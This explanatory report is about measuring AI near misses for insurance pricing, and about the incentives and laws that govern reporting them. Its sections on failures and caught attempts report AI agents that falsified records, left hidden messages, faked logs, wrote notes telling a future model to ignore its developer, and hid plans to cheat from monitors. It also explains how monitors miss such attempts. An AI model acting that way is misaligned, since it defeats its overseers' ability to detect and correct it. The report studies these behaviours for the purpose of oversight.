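Each index combines several data series. The appendix recalculates the ratio with one or two series left out to check whether a single unusual series accounts for the result. This check can't detect a bias that all the series share. The appendix also discusses biases in both indexes and whether the ratio measures what it is supposed to measure.

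Underreporting alone could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents that become public had fallen to a fifth of its former level in two years. That drop seems too large to result entirely from journalists losing interest, but their loss of interest could easily explain part of the decline. Usage is just as hard to measure. If an index counts the text that models process, an agent that reads 50 documents before it drafts a payment adds far more usage than an old chatbot that answered one question, though both perform one task that could go wrong.

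Even if the decline in the incident rate is accurate, it wouldn't justify lower premiums by itself, because insurers charge per policy. If a firm's AI use grew as fast as the index, it would have been about 20 times higher in 2025 than in 2023. At a fifth of the incident rate, the firm should have expected four times as many incidents. The ratio also counts every incident equally, whether it is a wrong refund or a death.

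### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest record of AI near misses, but the first indicator in that record, the disengagement, failed. Since the mid-2010s, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how often the system disengages. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails and hands over control, or when the test driver takes over for safety.

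Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers counted. In its first report, Google, whose project later became Waymo, said its cars disengaged, or switched out of self-driving mode, many thousands of times a year, and it left out the great majority as routine. It reported 69 times its drivers had taken over for safety. Google then simulated what would have happened if the drivers had done nothing, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of those cases, or about 19%. This was an early estimate of the escalation rate, and it was far more informative than the number of takeovers. But most readers of the reports looked only at miles per disengagement.

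In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first in miles per disengagement, with 18,050 against Waymo's 13,219. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. With so few events, its true figure could have been from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, a range that includes Waymo's. The ranking also didn't adjust for where the cars drove. A company could improve its score by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they took over, which would have made the tests more dangerous.

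In 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported only nine disengagements in roughly 860,000 miles of testing with a driver. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. A test driver would probably have stopped the car after the impact, so the low disengagement count from testing with drivers gave little indication of how the software would behave on its own with someone trapped underneath.

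In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed to replace disengagement reports with reports on specific events, such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The federal government has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Both give companies less discretion over what to report than disengagement reports do.

Meanwhile, Waymo has driven far enough for ordinary insurance claims to be informative. In December 2024 the company and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared its liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas:

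| Type of liability claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 |

Waymo had a stake in the result, and some of its claims were still open. But the gap is too large to be chance. Even with only two injury claims, the reduction is very likely at least 70%. The estimate became much firmer as the miles accumulated. An earlier comparison, over 3.8 million miles, had found no injury claims when about four would have been normal.

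The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had about 0.3 fatal accidents over the same distance. Zero deaths would have been the most likely result whether the cars were as safe as people or ten times safer. Claims could therefore be used to price self-driving cars' ordinary crashes before near misses had become a reliable guide, but the rarest losses remained as uncertain as before. The same could happen with an AI agent that drafts payments, if its failures are as hard to overlook as a dented bumper.

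### Failures that leave no record

Many AI near misses are easy to overlook. When a model makes up earnings data that it could not find, the invented figures look like real ones, so nobody knows there is a near miss to report. If the error later causes a loss, the client may not connect the loss with AI.

OpenAI has tried to find such failures in old ChatGPT conversations by searching for users whose mood got worse. AI judges read conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, and OpenAI found that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behavior. The method doesn't need users to report anything, but it misses failures that don't annoy anyone at the time. For example, a payment to the wrong supplier with a plausible account number would go unnoticed until the right supplier complained.

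Even when models are replaced quickly, an insurer can use near misses to estimate how often each one goes wrong before it is replaced. Suppose the insurer from the earlier pricing example, with 1,000 firms and 200 wrong drafts a year, has only four months before everyone moves to a new model. It will receive about 67 reports, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 25%. Over the same period it should expect only 0.07 severe claims, too few to estimate a frequency.

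The insurer can't so easily carry over the chance of escalation from one model to the next. Between Mythos 5 and its successors, the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's artificial test fell from 80% to 30% within months, and it could rise again with the next release. The model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI has since locked away, so the detailed record of the intrusion describes a system no customer will ever use. The insurer would have to repeat the relevant tests with each new model and keep only the parts of the event tree that concern banks, clerks and software checks.

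Deception is worse because it can make the count fall while the danger rises. Suppose the agents at those 1,000 firms produce 400 wrong drafts a year instead of 200, but have learned to alter the records for 300 of them so that the check finds no mismatch. Reports fall from 200 to 100, so the risk appears to have halved, even though errors have doubled and 300 of them now get past the first safeguard. Chance, fashion and lazy clerks also distort the count, but deceptive agents can adapt to whatever the insurer measures.

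Agents can do all of this without intending to. A developer that rewards a model for work without visible errors also rewards well-hidden mistakes. According to OpenAI's account of the models that broke into Hugging Face, increasingly complex cheating became more common during one training run because the training reinforced it.

### Caught attempts as precursors

Models have so far been fairly bad at deception, and each failed attempt is a precursor. An insurer or regulator could count these attempts as the NRC counts reactor trips, and would have a warning well before a model succeeded at a serious deception.

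Developers have recorded attempts at concealment that can be counted. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, built situations that tempted models to withhold or distort information. OpenAI's o3 model took such covert actions in 13% of the tests. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an unreleased model had written notes to its future self, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. The company found 27 such notes. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four intrusions, although Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

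Monitors can catch much of this when they are running. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' reasoning, which wasn't running on those tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

When developers train models against the misbehavior they catch, later misbehavior can become harder to detect. After special training, o3's rate of covert actions in the 2025 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model may have become more honest, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so some of the drop may have come from models behaving better when they suspected they were being observed. In a separate 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation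 for Beginners* likewise warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning, which would remove one of the main ways to detect attempted misbehavior.

A drop in caught attempts is ambiguous in the same way as a drop in pilots' reports, and interpreting either requires an outside estimate of the reporting rate. One way to get that estimate for AI is to compare two monitors that work differently. Suppose one checks the agent's actions and catches 40 attempts at concealment in a year, the other reads its reasoning and catches 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the monitors work independently, the second one has caught half of the first one's cases, which suggests that it catches about half of all attempts and that the total is around 60. The two monitors found 50 between them, so they would have missed about ten.

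Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate fish populations, but an AI system, unlike a fish, can persuade a monitor that nothing is wrong. If some attempts fool both monitors for the same reason, the two lists will overlap more than they would if the monitors missed things independently, and the estimate will be too low. Developers can test for this by planting transcripts of known deception and seeing how many each monitor finds. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything the new ones missed to be minor. But the planted cases have to resemble the deception that worries people most, and developers can only model them on deception that has already been caught.

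## Why deployers keep near misses from their insurers

A deployer that detects a near miss and tells its insurer will probably pay a higher premium. If it says nothing, it faces a penalty only if a severe claim follows and the insurer discovers the omission.

### What disclosure costs

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company uses AI agents to process payments for several thousand businesses, and pays $1 million a year for $25 million of liability cover. Shortly before renewal, it finds that an agent nearly sent a very large sum to the wrong account. If it tells the insurer, its premium will rise by 15% for three years:

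$1,000,000 × 0.15 × 3 = $450,000

If it says nothing, it might lose its cover when it needs it. Suppose the chance of a claim for the full $25 million over those three years is 0.5%. Suppose also that an insurer investigating such a claim has a 50% chance of discovering the concealment, and would then refuse to pay. The expected cost of silence is

$25,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 = $62,500

Disclosure costs about seven times as much. Some changes to the assumptions reverse the result, but others that sound just as important don't:

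| Change | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | $62,500 | Silence |
| The insurer always discovers concealment | $450,000 | $125,000 | Silence |
| The surcharge lasts one year | $150,000 | $62,500 | Silence |
| The surcharge is 2% | $60,000 | $62,500 | Disclosure |
| The chance of a claim is 4% | $450,000 | $500,000 | Disclosure |
| The chance of a claim is 2.5%, and the insurer discovers 90% of concealments | $450,000 | $562,500 | Disclosure |

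Better detection alone can't reverse the result, because a severe claim is so unlikely. The result would reverse only if the chance of a claim were above 3.6% or the surcharge were below about 2.1%.

The near miss should also raise the company's own estimate of its risk. The $450,000 surcharge is a fair price only if the event reveals an extra 1.8% chance of a $25 million claim. The total chance would then be 2.3%, and the expected cost of silence would be $287,500. The company would still save money on average by keeping quiet unless the insurer discovers more than 78% of concealments.

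An uninsured loss of $25 million could destroy the company, and its owners may be willing to pay much more than the expected cost to avoid that. But they would have to treat the loss as more than seven times its actual size before disclosure looked better. Limited liability makes silence more attractive. If the company has only $5 million of assets, its owners can't lose more than that, and the expected cost of silence falls to $12,500.

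US pilots face nearly the reverse of this choice, because a report to NASA can save them from a suspension.

### Why silence should look suspicious

In theory, companies shouldn't gain by keeping near misses from their insurers. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers who know a seller has information should assume the worst when the seller withholds it. By the same reasoning, an insurer that knows a company has records of near misses should assume the worst if the company withholds them.

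Suppose companies each had between zero and four serious near misses last year, with equal numbers of companies at each count. An insurer that knew every company's count would charge $800,000 to those with none and $100,000 more for each near miss, up to $1.2 million. If no company discloses its count, the insurer charges them all the average, $1 million.

Companies with no near misses or only one would then prove it and pay less. The average for those that stay silent rises to $1.1 million, so companies with two near misses now gain by disclosing. Their disclosure raises the average to $1.15 million, so companies with three disclose as well. Only companies with four stay silent, and the insurer can infer that number from their silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

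For companies to disclose near misses voluntarily, they must be able to prove their numbers at little cost. Insurers must be skeptical of companies that don't, and must know that every company has a record it could show.

Ronald Dye dropped the last condition in a 1985 paper on what managers tell investors. If some managers have no information, those with bad news can pretend to have none either. Suppose half the companies in the example don't log their agents' errors, and the insurer can't tell which half. Companies with up to two near misses still disclose them. Those with three or four stay silent, as do the companies without logs, and the insurer charges all of them about $1,043,000. A company with four near misses saves $157,000 a year, partly at the expense of the companies without logs.

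The saving shrinks as more companies keep logs. If 90% do, only companies with four near misses still hide them, and the insurer charges companies that report nothing about $1,129,000. Insurers would therefore benefit from knowing which customers keep logs, even before seeing the contents.

### Why a company might not look

A company can also avoid bad news by not collecting it. Neil Doherty and Paul Thistle showed in 1996 that customers may prefer not to learn their own risk if insurers can tell that they have looked. In the example, suppose the insurer knows which companies keep logs and insists on seeing them. A company without a log pays $1 million. If it starts one, it will pay between $800,000 and $1.2 million, and still $1 million on average. It would take on the cost of the log and an uncertain premium without lowering the premium it expects to pay.

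Similarly, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that laws requiring manufacturers to disclose product risks can lead them to investigate less, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves.

In the insurance example, when disclosure is voluntary and half the companies keep logs, a company that starts a log can show good results and hide bad ones. Its average premium falls from $1,043,000 to about $957,000, so a log is worth buying if it costs less than $86,000 a year. If the law requires companies to hand over whatever they record but doesn't require them to record anything, that benefit disappears, and regulators could end up with less near-miss data.

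This calculation leaves out the best reason to keep a log: the company can fix what it finds. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) offers some evidence that this reason is strong. Most of the lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators interviewed, all of whom deal with cyberattacks, acknowledged that companies might avoid testing their security because a court could later see the results. But they mostly regarded this as a theoretical problem, since the benefit of finding weaknesses early far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers disagreed. AI deployers may have a weaker motive to keep a log if they see a blocked transfer as proof that their safeguards work.

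### Underwriters who assume the best

Unraveling also requires insurers to treat silence as a bad sign, but underwriters at Lloyd's of London seem to do the opposite. In mid-2025 their trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, surveyed its members about how AI could cause insured losses. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, according to its *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

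Only 18% of responses rated customers' management of AI risk as inadequate. Another 45% rated it good enough to keep the risk acceptable in most cases, and 37% rated it good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss.

Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they had few claims to learn from and were "remote to insureds' use of AI", as the Lloyd's Market Association puts it. The association presents the results as opinions.

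Underwriters were most confident about the scenario closest to the accounting firm's, in which AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice or service. In this scenario, 89% of responses rated risk management as adequate, but 33% answered "don't know" when asked whether firms tested their AI under realistic conditions. At least some underwriters must therefore have rated risk management as adequate without knowing whether firms did this testing. More than half also thought such a loss could use up the whole policy limit.

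These percentages are based on very few responses. The association listed 65 scenarios and let members choose which to answer, so the 144 responses may come from fewer than 144 people. It published results for the four most popular scenarios, each of which received at most 19 responses. The 89% for the professional scenario therefore represents at most 17 responses.

Trout and colleagues contrast the underwriters' confidence with a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and a firm can manage a chatbot adequately without a mature system for agents. Still, if an underwriter assumes that customers who report nothing are safe, a company with four near misses has no reason to disclose them, and it might even pay a lower premium than a careful company that reports one.

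### What drivers and employers leave out

Insurers have seen experience rating suppress reports before. Suppose a driver has a $500 deductible and would lose a $200 annual discount for three years after a claim. Claiming for a $900 repair would bring in $400 and cost $600, so the driver pays for the repair and doesn't tell the insurer. Only repairs above $1,100 are worth a claim. The actuary Jean Lemaire calculated such thresholds in the 1970s, and actuaries call the behavior "hunger for bonus".

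Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Tibor Zavadil used the records of individual Dutch drivers to look for signs that people withhold claims. Under the Dutch discount scheme, some drivers have much more to lose from a claim than others, and the researchers found evidence that drivers respond to this difference. But some of the response could be more careful driving, which the discount is meant to encourage.

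Workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, has the same problem. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed several hundred firms in Quebec and found that experience rating was associated with more safety work, but also with more aggressive claims management. Both reduce the number of claims an insurer receives, but only safety work prevents injuries.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that some employers failed to record injuries because they feared higher workers' compensation costs or the loss of contracts. More than a third of the health practitioners it surveyed had felt pressure to give too little treatment so that the employer would not have to record an injury.

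In a 2008 study, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injury logs that federal rules required of 38 construction contractors with a fuller record of injuries. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs, while those with a good one had left out 47%. The study didn't isolate the effect of insurance premiums, but it shows that underreporting can be worst at the companies whose reports an insurer most needs.

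An AI deployer has more reason to hide a near miss than any of these drivers or employers had to hide an accident or injury. They gave up an insurance payment by not reporting, while the deployer gives up nothing because the insurer owes no money for a near miss. If premiums can suppress reports of real losses, they should suppress reports of near misses even more, and an insurer could mistake the lack of reports for safety.

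### What the law requires

The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it takes out insurance. The business must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a careful insurer that it should ask questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a careful insurer accepts the risk, or on what terms.

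If the accounting firm were British, it would have had to consider this duty when it renewed its policy in June, three months after the blocked transfer. A company legally knows only what its senior managers or the people who arrange its insurance know. The clerk who corrected the draft was probably in neither group. But the company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search of its information would reveal. A court might have to decide whether a reasonable search includes an AI agent's logs.

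The Act also treats people as knowing something if they suspected it and deliberately chose not to check. That would cover a manager who heard rumors of wrong transfers and told staff not to look into them, but probably not a company that had no particular suspicion and never bought a logging system.

The penalty depends on why the company said nothing. According to the Act's schedule of remedies, an insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium if the breach was deliberate or reckless. If the company was merely careless and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer reduces the claim in proportion:

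share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

The insurer would pay about 87% of the payment company's $25 million claim ($1 million ÷ $1.15 million), so the company would lose about $3.3 million. With a 0.25% chance of a claim followed by discovery, the expected cost of silence falls from $62,500 to about $8,000. The insurer has the burden of proving that the breach was deliberate or reckless, and an internal memo comparing the costs of silence and disclosure would help prove it.

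Suppose a company carelessly fails to tell its insurer about a near miss. If the insurer would have demanded different terms, beyond a higher price, the law lets it treat the policy as though it had contained those terms. The insurer could argue that it would have added an AI exclusion. If it succeeded, the company would receive nothing for an AI loss.

In every case, the insurer must show that it would have acted differently had it known about the near misses. This may be difficult for an insurer whose pricing formula leaves them out. The legal threat is therefore weakest where insurers ignore near misses. It becomes more credible once insurers price them, but companies then also have a reason to hide them, because disclosure could bring a surcharge.

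American law varies by state, but outside marine insurance a business must generally answer its insurer's questions truthfully. It doesn't have to volunteer other facts, though it must not fraudulently conceal them. An insurer that discovers an important false answer may be able to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. What a business must disclose therefore depends largely on what the application form asks, and some insurers have begun to ask about AI. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now require answers to structured questions about how a customer governs its use of AI. But a deployer may be able to answer questions about governance truthfully without mentioning a blocked transfer. To learn about near misses, the insurer would have to ask about them and define them.

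### When a company has a reason to speak

A *notice of circumstances* is a policyholder's formal warning to its insurer of an event that may lead to a claim. Most professional liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the mistake happened. But if a company gives notice this year, a claim from the same event next year can fall under this year's policy.

That protection is especially valuable when an insurer is about to narrow its cover, as many now are by adding AI exclusions. Suppose the payment company learns of an error that has a 3% chance of producing a $25 million claim next year, and expects an AI exclusion at renewal. Unless it gives notice before then, it would have no cover for that claim. Giving notice is worth 3% of $25 million, or $750,000, which exceeds the $450,000 surcharge. The company gains by giving notice as long as the chance of a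 claim is above 1.8%.

Most near misses fall far short of that, because nobody has suffered a loss that could lead to a claim. Policies usually require details such as what went wrong and who might sue, and in March the accounting firm could not have named a potential claimant. Standard general liability policies likewise require notice of an accident only when it may result in a claim, as Schwarcz and colleagues point out.

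Even if the firm had given notice, whether it was protected in September would have depended on the policy's wording, because the later loss had the same cause but involved a different payment. Notices of circumstances are therefore a poor source of near misses. Insurers will learn from them mainly about events that have already harmed someone, a little earlier than they would from claims.

### Keeping findings off paper

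Even if a company wants to tell its insurer about a near miss, its lawyers may advise against writing the event down. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If the client sued over September's loss, a written record of the March transfer could help show that the firm had known about the fault for six months and hadn't fixed it.

Two legal protections can keep documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to consultants the lawyer hires. Work-product immunity covers material that someone prepared because they reasonably expected a lawsuit.

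Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection fits near misses well. A clerk who logs a blocked transfer isn't asking for legal advice and doesn't expect anyone to sue. Most of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said the protections also fit poorly with security tests that companies run before any attack. Because such records are hard to protect, some lawyers try to control what they contain. One received an alarming assessment of a client's security and asked the testers to leave it as a draft.

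None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report after an attack, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

Several lawyers blamed court rulings that denied protection to investigators' reports, especially a 2020 decision against the bank Capital One. One lawyer said that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none.

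Lawyers also choose which events investigators may document, and they were more likely to want a report if the client's security had been strong than if it had been very poor. Some avoided written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements, the client makes three, and a later attack exploits one of the other six, a plaintiff can argue that the client knew about the weakness and didn't fix it. Any reports an insurer did collect would therefore make clients' security look better than it was.

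One lawyer asked for full reports only on incidents that hadn't affected anyone, because then nobody was likely to sue and the client could safely learn from them. By that reasoning, a company can write more freely about a near miss, such as a blocked transfer, than about a completed transfer. But the same fault could cause a real loss six months later, and then someone might sue.

For the study, researchers conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. They took notes instead of recording because participants were uneasy about being recorded, and they didn't interview companies' own general counsels. They acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the findings probably describe that part of the market fairly well.

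The lawyers may also be too cautious. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on secrecy partly protects the lawyers' position in a business that technical experts would otherwise run.

### How insurers take part in the concealment

Insurers often bring in the lawyers themselves, even though they then lose the information they need to set prices. An investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the emergency numbers on many cyber policies go straight to a law firm. Insurers keep panels of approved firms, and an earlier study found one law firm on 80% of the panels. The lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to forbid written reports.

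The insurers then "virtually never" receive anything in writing from the investigators. Instead, lawyers answer their factual questions by phone, sometimes inaccurately. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers copy or photograph them.

Lawyers said they mainly feared losing legal protection if they shared documents. Some also said an insurer could use the findings to refuse a claim or raise the premium, the two costs in the payment company's calculation. Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that acting on this second reason is always ethical, because some of these lawyers may represent the insurer as well as the policyholder.

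Insurers accept the arrangement partly because they pay if the client loses in court. A damaging report could cost an insurer millions of dollars on the current claim, while its lessons would improve prices only gradually. These effects also fall on different departments, and underwriters told the researchers they wanted the reports, while claims staff were less interested. Some people in the industry also thought insurers feared losing customers if they demanded more information, or wouldn't know how to use what they got.

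In a stronger claim about AI, Trout and colleagues write that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders "bury damning information" to protect them from lawsuits. Their only source is this study by Schwarcz and colleagues. In an earlier article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout writes more precisely that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

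The interviews show that insurers choose and pay the lawyers who limit what investigators write down. Insurers accept the result, though several were frustrated by how little they learned. Nothing in the interviews shows that insurers ordered anyone to hide a finding. The interviews also concern cyberattacks that had already happened, not near misses, and none of them was about AI.

Trout and colleagues also argue that no voluntary system is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation. They don't test this claim, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are partial counterexamples, although other companies had already noticed some of those events. The argument applies at least as well to deployers, because sharing a near miss with their insurer could raise their premiums as well as hurt their reputation.

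In the same report, Trout and colleagues suggest that data on AI incidents may be easier to share than data on cyberattacks. Reporting how often a model invents facts, for example, doesn't help attackers or expose anyone's personal data, and a database could remove company names. Deployers would then have fewer reasons for secrecy, but they would still fear lawsuits or higher premiums when an insurer needs names for experience rating.

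Insurers have sometimes obtained information by insisting on it. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigator's report, and the client handed it over. Another insurer held reviews with clients only after paying them, so that they would no longer fear losing the claim. But the clients and their lawyers often still said little, even though the insurer could and did decline to renew their policies.

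The payment card industry gets information about breaches through contracts signed in advance. A company that accepts cards must let an approved investigator examine any breach of card data and share the results with the industry's standards council. The company's lawyers can't easily refuse, because it agreed to the investigation before the breach occurred. One cyber insurer had drafted a similar clause that would give it every report an investigator produced, but at the time of the interviews the insurer wasn't yet pressing customers to accept the clause.

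An AI insurer could likewise write policies that require a monthly count of blocked transfers. Changes in the law could make customers less afraid to agree, and several current proposals are meant to do this. Without such changes, the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to an insurer that doesn't require the count.

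## Laws and proposals for collecting AI near misses

In 2025 and 2026, several US states passed laws that require some companies to report AI incidents, and industry groups and researchers proposed other ways to collect them. An insurer can judge each scheme by whether it covers events without harm, who must report, whether insurers can see the resulting data, and whether anyone can use a report against the company that filed it. Most existing reporting duties fall on developers, but most companies that need cover for AI mistakes are deployers.

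### State laws for developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Developers have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert) set a 72-hour deadline, but neither takes effect until January 1, 2027.

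The three laws are much alike. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that the Illinois definitions closely follow those in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

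- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

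Only the last can happen without harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is also very high. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A $50 million loss would use up the largest AI policies now on sale, but it is only a twentieth of the property damage threshold.

The intrusion at Hugging Face was an early test of California's definition. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The fourth category could arguably have applied, because OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill rather than one designed to provoke deception. But that category also requires a material increase in the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the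 first to judge whether the risk has increased, and it has good reasons to conclude that it hasn't.

Legislators had considered a broader definition. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as a critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was harmed. New York's legislature passed similar wording in 2025, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to the law California enacted. Both definitions included precursors, while the laws that replaced them mostly cover accidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion.

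Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen a law it had opposed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends that compulsory reports cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for rules on what data developers must preserve, and for trials of safe harbors, which are legal limits on how anyone can use a report against the company that filed it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect rules elsewhere in the US and abroad.

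Even a broader definition would leave out most insured companies, because the Illinois text applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and only a few companies do. Members of the public, such as the accounting firm's clerk, may also report incidents, but the blocked transfer would not have qualified as one.

Developers' reports could still help an insurer of deployers. If a model has a fault that makes it ignore instructions, every firm that uses the model is exposed to that fault, and the insurer can adjust its price for all of them. But the insurer would not learn from these reports which firms have good checks.

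Insurers will see little of what developers report. California's emergency services office will publish combined, anonymized information once a year from 2027, and the Illinois text gives that state's agency until January 2029 to publish its first such report. An Illinois incident report needs only a date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, though the state's form also includes a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. None of these items shows which safeguards held or how heavily customers were using the model, so an insurer couldn't use them to calculate how likely an incident is to escalate or how often incidents occur for a given amount of use.

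Developers that report get little protection. Illinois exempts the reports from its public-records law, but they go to the attorney general, and the exemption alone wouldn't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own records in a lawsuit. The penalty for not reporting is also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a "large" developer, since the law requires such a developer to have revenue above $500 million. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI points out that the same limit applies to incidents that kill more than 50 people.

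*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, makes a reasonable case that compulsory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports the laws' safety plans and public disclosures better than it supports an incident definition that excluded the largest known incident of the year.

### European rules and drafts in Congress

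Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure, but not paying invoices. An incident is serious only if it leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report, and less time for deaths and major disruptions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026.

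Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities immediately when they identify a serious incident. The authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days, so a company that reports can expect attention from its regulator. That attention is sensible after an injury, but it would discourage companies from reporting near misses.

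Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if it hurt no one. GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned.

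The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. Wei and Heim list bills from 2024 that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. CSIS notes that a newer discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan contains federal reporting provisions. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal database suggests requiring reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and weapons threats, and making near-miss reports voluntary. Federal action could also weaken the state laws, and the accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns that some may face challenges under an executive order on AI.

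| Scheme | Events without harm | Who must report | What insurers can see | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only some cases of deception by a model | Developers of the largest models | Combined annual reports | Exemption from public-records requests |
| EU Article 73 | No | Providers of high-risk systems | No individual reports | Confidentiality, but regulators must respond |
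| EU code for general-purpose models | Some security breaches | Developers that sign it | No individual reports | Confidentiality |

### Systems modeled on aviation

In 2023, before any of these laws existed, the researcher Kris Shrishak proposed an aviation-style system for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that databases built from news reports mostly record problems after they have hurt someone. Shrishak wanted developers and deployers to report near misses to a voluntary, confidential system that would not punish them. The proposal therefore covered events and companies that most later laws left out.

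In November 2025, Wei and Heim examined more generally how to design such a system. They identified seven choices: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does next. They then compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

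Wei and Heim's most important finding for insurers is that a reporting system can rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies accountable for them, because companies won't volunteer mistakes to someone who may fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Pricing is hard to place in either system, because an insurer wants to learn from reports, like a safety researcher, but a company that pays a surcharge after reporting will see it as a fine.

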